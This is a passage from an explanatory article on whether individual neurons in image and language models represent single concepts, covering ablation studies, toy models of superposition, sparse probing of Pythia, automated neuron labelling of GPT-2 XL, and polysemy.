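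Removing the more selective neurons did not do more damage. The researchers ranked the neurons by class selectivity index and by the damage their removal caused, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The result was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so in the CIFAR-10 network the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons were no more important than others.

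Networks that depend heavily on individual neurons also seem to generalize less well. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images withstood losing neurons better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization made networks more robust to this loss and their neurons less selective. The researchers suggested that highly selective neurons may be harmful, and that optimizing images to activate single neurons may mislead people about how networks work.

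Their index measures selectivity only for categories, and they say the results may not hold for selectivity for features. A curve detector is active for photographs from almost every category, so its index is close to zero no matter how cleanly it detects curves. The experiment can't show whether such neurons matter.

### The damage to each category

A network can lose most of its ability to recognize one category while its overall accuracy barely changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations and measured the damage to each category separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They used AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on 365 kinds of scene.

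One neuron in conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the category "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the 256 neurons in conv5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

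Each of the 365 categories has only 200 test images, so picking the worst-hit one will turn up some sizable losses by chance. To control for this, the researchers rotated the layer's axes at random, set one of the new axes to zero and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a neuron. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the worst losses were smaller than those from removing neurons. So the neuron axes are special in how the network uses them, as well as in how well they match people's labels.

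Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. But removing more selective neurons did cause larger losses in the worst-hit category. The selectivity scores also helped predict which category that would be. A simple classifier, trained on neurons from three networks and tested on neurons from two others, named the right category 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing.

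The two studies are therefore compatible. A bed neuron matters a lot for bedrooms and very little for other scenes, and averaging over all categories hides the difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some neurons matter for most categories, some for particular ones and some for none.

The network doesn't rely on one neuron to recognize a category either. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given category. Averaged over the categories, accuracy fell by about 28 points after five neurons and by more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number at random made almost no difference. In the categories they show in detail, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 neurons were removed. That is a small share of the layer's 256 neurons, but far more than the one that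 a one-to-one match would predict.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to avoid two weaknesses of ablation. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one does little damage even though the information is essential. Removing a neuron from a trained network also can't show whether the network could have learned the task without such a neuron, because training set the other weights with that neuron present.

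They changed the training instead. A network normally learns by reducing a number called the loss, which measures its classification errors. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

Training discourages selective neurons when α is negative and encourages them when it is positive. The term didn't apply to the output layer, whose neurons have to be selective. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting.

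For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training produced an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. Accuracy fell below that level only when the index was about 0.10 or less. On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy, but a ResNet20 could lose more than half of its selectivity without becoming less accurate. Losing nearly all of it reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

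Encouraging selectivity did much more harm. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell significantly even at the smallest positive α and was about 25% at α = 5. This may be because a neuron that responds to only one category can't detect parts that many categories share.

A network could in principle satisfy the penalty by rotating its axes, so that combinations of neurons were selective even though single neurons were not. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply rotated their axes. In the last two convolutional layers, however, their selectivity stayed about the same. The output layer has to tell the categories apart using these two layers, so they probably have to contain some selective combinations.

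These results are consistent with the damage that Zhou and colleagues measured. An ordinary network relies on its bed neuron to recognize bedrooms, but a network trained under the penalty can learn to recognize them another way. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selective neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, though they tested only convolutional image classifiers.

The penalty also applies only to selectivity for categories, not for concepts in general. It would discourage even a perfect dog neuron, which has a high index for every breed, but would hardly affect a neuron for curves or for a texture that appears in most categories. The networks with low selectivity may therefore still have many neurons that each detect one recognizable thing.

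## A small network with more concepts than neurons

Olah and colleagues suspected that InceptionV1 mixes cars into its dog neurons to save neurons. But nobody has a complete list of the features InceptionV1 represents, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks on invented features. They found that superposition occurs in these networks, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. They could also study when and why it occurs.

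### Room for overlapping directions

A layer of 500 neurons can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other, but far more if they only have to be nearly at right angles. To measure the overlap of two directions, we multiply their weights neuron by neuron and add up the products. For directions of length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of directions with overlaps within a small fixed distance of 0 can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. With 500 neurons, even two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, which puts them within three degrees of a right angle.

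But the overlaps can't all be zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and evidence, gives a lower bound. If a layer with m neurons stores d features as directions of length 1, with d larger than m, the squares of all the overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For 5,000 features in 500 neurons, the total is at least 45,000, spread over about 25 million ordered pairs, so a typical overlap is at least 0.042.

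When one feature is active, it therefore shifts the readings of the others by about 4% of its own value. This false signal is called interference. A later layer can easily filter out 4%, but the errors add up when many features are active together. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, 50 active features would typically shift each reading by √50 × 4.2% ≈ 30%.

### The toy model

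The network receives a list of feature values, x, and has to rebuild the list after passing it through a layer with fewer neurons than there are features. The activations of that layer are h, and the rebuilt list is x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. An active feature adds its direction, multiplied by its value, to h. To read a feature back, the network computes the dot product of h and that feature's direction, adds a constant from b, and replaces a negative result with zero.

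Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over the features and the training inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. In a real classifier some features also matter more than others, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that a detector for floppy ears may be among the most useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Real features are often absent too, since most positions in a photograph don't contain a curve or a dog's head.

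When a network has two neurons and five features of differing importance, how it stores them depends on how rare they are. If the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

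Networks with 20 features and five neurons, or 80 features and 20 neurons, behave similarly. As features become rarer, the less important ones start to share dimensions first, and the most important ones keep their own for longer. A version of the network without ReLU never stores more features than it has neurons, however rare they are. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI have reproduced the main results.

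### Five features in two neurons

Suppose the pentagon's five features are dog, teapot, boat, violin and cactus, with directions of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. The table shows each neuron's activation when one feature is present with a value of 1. Activations can be negative because this network has no ReLU in its middle layer.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
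| Teapot | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| Boat | −0.99 | −0.16 |
| Violin | −0.16 | −0.99 |
| Cactus | 0.89 | −0.45 |

Neither neuron stands for one thing. Neuron 1 is most active for cacti, and any threshold low enough to catch dogs also lets in every cactus. Neuron 2 has the same problem with dogs and teapots. The network can still find dogs by combining the two:

dog reading = 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2

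This gives 1 for a dog, 0.31 for a cactus or a teapot, and −0.81 for a boat or a violin. The next table lists all five readings for three images, then the output after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU.

| Image | | Dog | Teapot | Boat | Violin | Cactus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | Reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| | Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and boat | Reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
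| | Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and teapot | Reading | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| | Output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only a dog is present, ReLU removes the two negative readings and the bias removes the two small positive ones, leaving only "dog". The bias also lowers the dog's own output to 0.69. Trained networks compensate for this by changing the length of the directions, but they still lose very faint features, because the bias removes a dog with a value below 0.31 along with the interference.

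When an image contains both a dog and a boat, the network misses both and detects a teapot that isn't there. The directions for "dog" and "boat" are 144 degrees apart, so they largely cancel, and what remains points toward "teapot", which lies between them. A dog and a teapot together don't cause this error, because their directions are neighbors and strengthen each other.

### Why rarity makes sharing cheap

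Suppose each of the five features is present in 1% of 10,000 images, independently of the others, and all are equally important. A network that uses its two neurons for two of the features misses the other three whenever they appear. Each miss adds a squared error of 1, and each feature appears in about 100 images, so the total loss is about 300.

If we make the pentagon's directions 1.2 times as long and change the bias to −0.45, a feature on its own has an output of exactly 1. Errors then occur only in images with at least two features. Each of the ten possible pairs appears in about one image. Five of the pairs are 144 degrees apart, and each adds 2.2 to the squared error, because the network misses both features and gives a false output of 0.45 for a third. The other five pairs are neighbors, and each adds 0.4 because both outputs are too high. The total is about 13, compared with 300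 for the network with dedicated neurons.

If p is the probability that a feature is present, the loss per image is 3p for dedicated neurons and, when p is small, roughly 13p² for the pentagon. Doubling p doubles the first loss but quadruples the second, so sharing loses its advantage as features become common. A network with dedicated neurons can reduce its loss slightly by outputting the average value of each feature it ignores, instead of zero. The two arrangements then have the same loss when each feature is present in about a quarter of the images.

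Rarity would not help without ReLU. For a network without it, and with inputs that vary independently, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

L ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum runs over the features and falls as the network represents more of them. The second runs over pairs of different features and measures interference. If all the features are equally important, dropping three of them gives a loss of 3, while the pentagon gives 7.5. Shortening the pentagon's directions lowers its loss to 3 at best. Making the features rarer doesn't change this comparison, because even a single active feature disturbs the other readings and nothing removes the disturbance.

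### Importance and features that appear together

A network with two features and one neuron shows how importance and rarity interact. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, so that the neuron is positive for one and negative for the other. If it stores both, it makes an error only when both are present, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each.

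We can extend their example by giving the first feature an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I. The expected losses are then:

- I × p if the network ignores the second feature
- p if it ignores the first feature
- (1 + I) × p² if it stores both

The network does better by storing both features than by ignoring the second when p is below I/(1 + I). If the second feature is as important as the first, that threshold is 50%. If it is only a tenth as important, storing it helps only when each feature is present in fewer than 9% of inputs. If it is ten times as important, the network does better by giving it the whole neuron unless p is below 9%.

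Elhage and colleagues ran this experiment with features that vary between 0 and 1. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten networks for each combination of importance and rarity. Each network's neuron stored only the first feature, only the second, or both, with fairly sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research repeated the experiment and found that the boundaries look quite different when ReLU is replaced with other activation functions.

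*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) treats the problem as dividing a limited number of dimensions among features, each of which gets some fraction of a dimension. In its model, as Shi and colleagues summarize it, the most important features get a whole dimension and the least important get nothing. Features in between share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values. For a feature that is either present or absent, it equals 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, where p is the fraction of inputs in which the feature is present, so it exceeds 3 when p is below 21% or above 79%.

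Which features share also depends on how often they appear together. Elhage and colleagues found that when features appear together, their networks store them at right angles if there is room, and otherwise side by side, where they strengthen each other like the dog and the teapot. The networks tend to store features that never appear together in opposite directions. If real networks do the same, a polysemantic neuron should mostly respond to things that are seldom in the same photograph, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

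### Adding ReLU to the middle layer

The pentagon shows that a network can store more features than it has neurons, but it doesn't explain why some neurons respond to one feature and others to several. The middle layer has no ReLU, so rotating the pentagon doesn't change the output. We could turn it until "dog" lined up exactly with neuron 1, and the network would work equally well.

Elhage and colleagues therefore applied ReLU to the middle layer too, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks had both kinds of neuron. A weakness of this version is that the network only has to copy its input. The added ReLU just makes that harder, so the network learns to work around it.

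In a third version the network needs that ReLU, because it has to compute the absolute value of each feature. One neuron can handle positive values and another negative ones:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With two neurons per feature, a layer of 40 neurons has room for 20 features, but Elhage and colleagues gave it 100. When features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When features were rare enough, the network used neurons that mixed several of them to compute approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons stayed monosemantic, especially those for the most important features, while a few mixed many features.

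Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight from one feature and smaller weights from others. Nearly all their strongest activations would come from the main feature, and their weaker ones from a mixture. A researcher who collected the top-activating examples would name such a neuron after its main feature. This could partly explain why AlexNet's fc6.1199 looked like a monarch detector in its top 60 images but responded weakly to many other things, though nobody has traced that neuron's weights to check.

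### What the toy model leaves open

The toy models show that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition causes the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. They expect superposition and the two kinds of neuron to carry over, but are much less sure about the pentagons and other regular shapes.

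The researchers chose the small network's features, along with their rarity and importance, but in a photograph, nobody knows whether "dog" is one feature or a combination of snout, fur and ears. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes superposition harder to test, because the list of features in a small network depends on what a much larger network would do.

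Another difference is that the basic toy model only stores features, while a middle layer of an image network has to compute new ones. Shi and colleagues describe experiments that show why this difference matters. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 rare features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. They concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the setup had accidentally mixed the features in the target output, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

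Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task. With squared errors, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons, with five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron. So rare features aren't always enough to make a network share neurons for computation. The absolute-value network did share neurons with squared errors, which suggests that sharing depends heavily on the details of the task and the loss.

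### Other causes of mixed neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows with theory and experiments how this can happen by accident. A network starts with random weights, so two features may by chance both have their largest weight to the same neuron. Noise in the activations, or a penalty that keeps most of them near zero, then strengthens the overlap. If the two features seldom appear together, the overlap causes few errors, so there is little pressure during training to remove it.

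These accidents needn't be rare. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result that a constant fraction of features can share neurons even when neurons outnumber features. As a simple illustration, if each feature is assigned to a neuron at random and there are as many neurons as features, about 63% of the features share a neuron with another. With twice as many neurons the figure is 39%, and with ten times as many it is about 10%.

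A network's starting values can also prevent mixing. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer, 2022) describes toy networks whose biases started out negative, so that fewer neurons were active at first. These networks had a lower loss than the best ones trained with a penalty on activations, and their neurons were about as monosemantic. The amount of mixing in a trained network therefore depends on its starting values as well as on what would be best for the task.

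Features can also be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons, like the dog and car signals after a 45-degree rotation. Every neuron then responds to several features, even though no two features interfere. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons mainly as a result of this choice of axes, and its examples include a ResNet50 neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars. However, it acknowledges that activation functions partly counteract the misalignment, and Bau and colleagues' rotation test shows that the concepts they could measure in AlexNet aren't usually misaligned with the neurons. Misalignment could still explain some of the neurons that matched no concept.

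A third possibility is that the network doesn't represent the feature as a direction. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, with exactly one of them on for a dog and both on or both off for a cat. Each neuron is on for half the dogs and half the cats, and no weighted sum of the two separates the animals. Elhage and colleagues expect such nonlinear codes to be rare because the next layer can't decode them in a single step. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) accepts superposition as a possible cause of only some polysemantic neurons, and it gives a reason to doubt that directions fully explain how networks represent features. The researchers multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same factor. This left the activations' direction unchanged, but the meaning of the activations in later layers changed.

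Finally, some neurons may only appear to be mixed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron in a language model can seem to respond to several concepts when its inputs only share a word with several meanings. The neuron for mop-like texture in ResNet50 is a similar case.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, at least in principle.

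| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | Later layers can read more features from the layer than it has neurons |
| Accidents of training | Neurons stay mixed when there are plenty to spare, and new starting weights change which features share |
| Right angles, but not aligned with neurons | A single rotation gives every feature its own axis |
| Nonlinear code | No weighted sum of neurons recovers the feature, but a further nonlinear step does |

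Counting features is the most direct of these tests, but it requires a list of the features in a real network. It is easier to widen a layer and see whether the mixing decreases. Superposition predicts that it will, and it did in the SemanticLens comparison of narrow and wide networks. But accidental collisions also become less common in wider layers. They should decrease only gradually, while superposition should disappear once there are enough neurons for every feature worth storing.

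Kong and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, split neurons into a larger number of neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of weights the same. In networks trained on logical tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where each neuron had to represent many features. The improved accuracy suggests that sharing neurons had been causing errors, as superposition would, whereas purely accidental sharing between features that rarely occur together should do little harm.

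The test for a nonlinear code can also be misleading, because a weighted sum that recovers a feature poorly may be a sign of superposition instead. When one neuron stores two features as directions, the best linear reading recovers only half of each feature's variation, no matter how rare the features are. A reading with ReLU recovers nearly all of it when they are rare.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) considers several of these explanations and adopts superposition as a working hypothesis. The toy models make that reasonable, but several causes can operate in the same network, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes to the mixed neurons of a trained network.

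## Language models and larger networks

In the toy models, features share neurons when they are numerous and individually rare. Text has many such features because it has a huge number of possible word combinations, almost all of which rarely occur. If language models behave like the toy models, the neurons in their early layers should each respond to many features, unlike the edge and curve detectors in InceptionV1.

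A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token that its layers update one after another. Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. One part, called attention, moves information between tokens. The other, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), contains the neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step, it computes

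a = σ(W_in h + b_in)

new h = h + W_out a + b_out

Here h is the token's list of numbers, a is the list of neuron activations, and σ is a function similar to ReLU. Each neuron has one activation per token, much as a channel in an image network has one per position. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes can be special for the same reason as in AlexNet.

### Word combinations in the early layers

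Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that match more than 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family. The models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights and biases). Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature using at most k neurons from one layer. With k = 1, this is a search for a dog neuron. They scored the classifiers on new text with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

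F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the early layers, they chose 21 two-word terms whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A neuron for "social security" should fire when the two words appear together, but not when either appears with a different word. They found many single neurons that passed this test almost perfectly.

Recordings of the same neurons on a much wider range of text showed that each neuron also fired for many different, unrelated word combinations. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model fires for "prime factors" but also for "International Coven", presumably the beginning of "International Covenant". The first test could not detect this mixing because it had not included the other combinations.

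The network can still distinguish the terms by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer fire for "social security", and each also fires for other things, sometimes more strongly. But those other things differ between neurons, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed. As an illustration, if each neuron fired for one in a hundred word pairs, independently of the others, only one pair in a million would activate all three.

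Word pairs are especially suited to this kind of sharing because only one pair can end at any given token. Two pairs therefore can't cancel each other as the dog and the boat did in the pentagon network.

The weights provide more indirect evidence. In toy models, neurons that share features tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive unless several inputs agree. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two quantities for every neuron and found that this pattern was strongest in the early layers of all seven models. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest, but training could produce large weights and biases for other reasons. The experiment shows that features share neurons and that later layers could separate them. It tested only 21 terms, far fewer than the neurons in a layer, so it doesn't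 show how many features there are.

### Neurons for French and for Go code

Gurnee and colleagues expected features that describe a whole passage, such as being in French or being computer code, to have their own neurons instead of sharing them. These features affect the prediction of almost every token, so errors in reading them would make many predictions worse. They may also be active together with many other features, which would make sharing neurons harder.

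The researchers found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that rarely activate outside one context. These included neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the billion-parameter model fires on it only when the surrounding code is in Go. That could help later layers handle the same word differently in different languages.

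They then ablated single neurons and measured the rise in the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, the loss rose by 0.2%. Other contexts were nearly unaffected in both models. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons and the effect was 40 times smaller, so larger models may spread their handling of French over more neurons, though two models are too few to establish this as a rule.

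These neurons come closer to a dog neuron than anything in the middle layers of InceptionV1, though they have exceptions. The French neuron also fires on French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments, which programmers write in ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons respond to one feature each but say that proving it is extremely difficult, because a second meaning could occur once in a billion tokens and a random sample would miss it.

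Another neuron detects the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but when the researchers counted its activations in raw text, fewer than half came from titles. The rest came from section headings, which hardly affected the score because they are a small share of all the text that isn't a title. The two meanings are closely related, and "heading" describes the neuron better than "title", but the researchers could have missed an unrelated meaning the same way.

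Splitting also occurs in language models. The researchers found neurons for the names of athletes in particular sports, so a classifier for "athlete" would need several neurons even if each responded to only one concept. On closer study, most of these neurons responded to everything about their sport, not just athletes' names, and the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

The contrast between layers therefore differs from the one in InceptionV1, which helps explain why early image neurons match single features. Being close to the pixels can't be enough, because early neurons in a language model are just as close to their input, yet they mix many features. The number of features explains both cases better, since there are few kinds of edges but very many word combinations. However, Gurnee and colleagues chose features that they expected to have dedicated neurons, so their middle-layer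 examples don't show how common such neurons are.

More recent work also finds selective neurons in middle layers, but it is weaker evidence for one neuron per concept. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used a standard personality questionnaire whose 60 statements each measure one of five traits, such as extraversion. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the neurons that best separated one trait from the others were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Neurons selected for different traits overlapped much less than they would by chance.

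With only 60 statements, some neurons may have ranked well by luck. Harada and Hamada also prompted the model to name the trait, so a neuron could have been active because of the answer the model was about to give. When they raised and lowered the activations of selected neurons, they could often change which trait a classifier predicted from the model's activations, but they had less control over the trait the model named. They also changed 30% of the neurons in a layer or model at once, which is very different from removing one French neuron.

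### Labeling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Searches for chosen features don't show what a typical neuron does. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to find out by having GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Atkinson and Feucht describe the method in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of course notes. For each neuron, the researchers did the following:

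1. They ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most, with the activation on each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. They gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

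A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. For a stricter score, the researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took too much computation for most neurons, but where they tried it, the correlation was a reasonable substitute.

According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers found most of those neurons uninteresting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even though the test text included excerpts that strongly activate the neuron being explained. A correlation of 0.147 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Scores fell in later layers, and fell sharply when the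 researchers tested the method on larger models.

These scores measure how well GPT-4 can describe a neuron, not how many things the neuron responds to. A neuron with two unrelated meanings can get a low score, but so can a neuron with one meaning that has no short name. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the scores improved when it generated counterexamples and revised its explanations. So the result doesn't show that only one neuron in 300 has a single meaning.

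The trend by layer illustrates the problem. If the scores measured mixing, early neurons would be the least mixed, which contradicts the results for two-word terms in Pythia. But an early neuron often responds to particular tokens, and an explanation that names a few of them can predict many of its strong activations. A later neuron may have one meaning that depends on the whole passage, and such a meaning is harder for GPT-4 to apply token by token. So both findings can be correct, although nobody seems to have tested this on the same neurons.

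The researchers also looked for combinations of neurons that are easier to explain. They started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. But the procedure adjusts each direction to match its explanation, so high scores are expected and don't show that the model uses these directions.

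A stricter test is whether a neuron fires for all text that refers to the concept in its explanation, and for no other text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied this test to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

### The same neuron on different texts

A neuron's apparent meaning also depends on which texts researchers use to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer from Google. They collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in each of several datasets. The top sentences from one dataset could seem to share a simple pattern, while those from another dataset seemed to share a different one for the same neuron.

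The researchers attribute this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow part of possible English. Suppose a neuron responds to both legal language and recipes. It would look like a legal neuron when tested on court rulings and a cooking neuron when tested on cookbooks.

Collecting more text doesn't necessarily give a fuller picture of what a neuron responds to. The early Pythia neuron that fires for "prime factors" responded to a wide range of phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The larger sample made the neuron look simpler because one rare feature accounted for most of the strongest activations.

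The same concern applies to ImageNet, which has few pictures of, for example, medical scans or circuit diagrams. Researchers who label a neuron from ImageNet photographs therefore don't know how it would respond to other kinds of images.

### A neuron for a word or for several meanings

Some neurons look mixed only because they respond to a word with several meanings, such as "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, published in April 2026, measures how much this affects claims about mixed neurons.

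The researchers compared the neuron activations that pairs of sentences produce at a chosen word. They used 407 words with at least two quite different meanings and sorted the pairs in two ways.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" for money in both | "Bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word used with two different meanings produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. If neurons mainly represented meanings, synonyms would have produced the more similar activations.

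Standard measures of polysemanticity don't account for this. When the researchers applied such measures to their sentences, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly mixed neuron contained the same word. Those sentences were built around ambiguous words, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary text, though such words are common there too.

The effect on the neurons themselves was smaller. In GPT-2, the researchers identified neurons that respond reliably to one word whatever its meaning, and corrected the polysemanticity score for this. After the correction, 6.5% of the neurons labelled polysemantic in one layer lost that label, as did an average of 10.4% across all layers. The correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, so the true figure may be higher. On this evidence, though, most neurons labelled polysemantic keep that label.

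The researchers also say that the effect isn't merely inherited from the input, but their figures don't support this. They express the effect as a ratio:

(similarity for same word, different meaning − similarity for synonyms) / (highest similarity − lowest similarity)

Here the highest similarity is for the same word with the same meaning, and the lowest is for unrelated words. By the paper's criterion, a higher ratio in the neurons than in the model's input would show that the layers add something. The input's ratio was 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the model. In GPT-2's neurons, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29, which suggests that the model starts with the word and gradually separates its meanings.

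This doesn't weaken the main point, because a neuron that responds to a word has one describable meaning wherever the signal comes from. It also doesn't explain the early Pythia neurons, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" share no words.

### Larger networks and clearer neurons

Researchers found most of these mixed neurons in networks that are small by current standards. A larger network has more neurons, so it could give more features their own neuron, but it may also represent more features.

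In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported neurons that respond to particular people and fictional characters. They found them in the image-processing half of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. One neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, pictures of spiders and an image of the written word "spider". A neuron that responds to a person's photograph, drawing and written name is more like Quiroga's cells in the human brain than any neuron in InceptionV1 is. But because the Spider-Man neuron also responds to spiders, it is hard to judge how precisely it represents the character. It may represent everything associated with him.

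CLIP learned from far more images than InceptionV1. To test whether scale makes neurons easier to understand, Zimmermann and colleagues used a sample of neurons from nine vision networks instead of a few impressive ones. People didn't find the neurons of larger networks, or of networks trained on more data, easier to understand. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old at the time.

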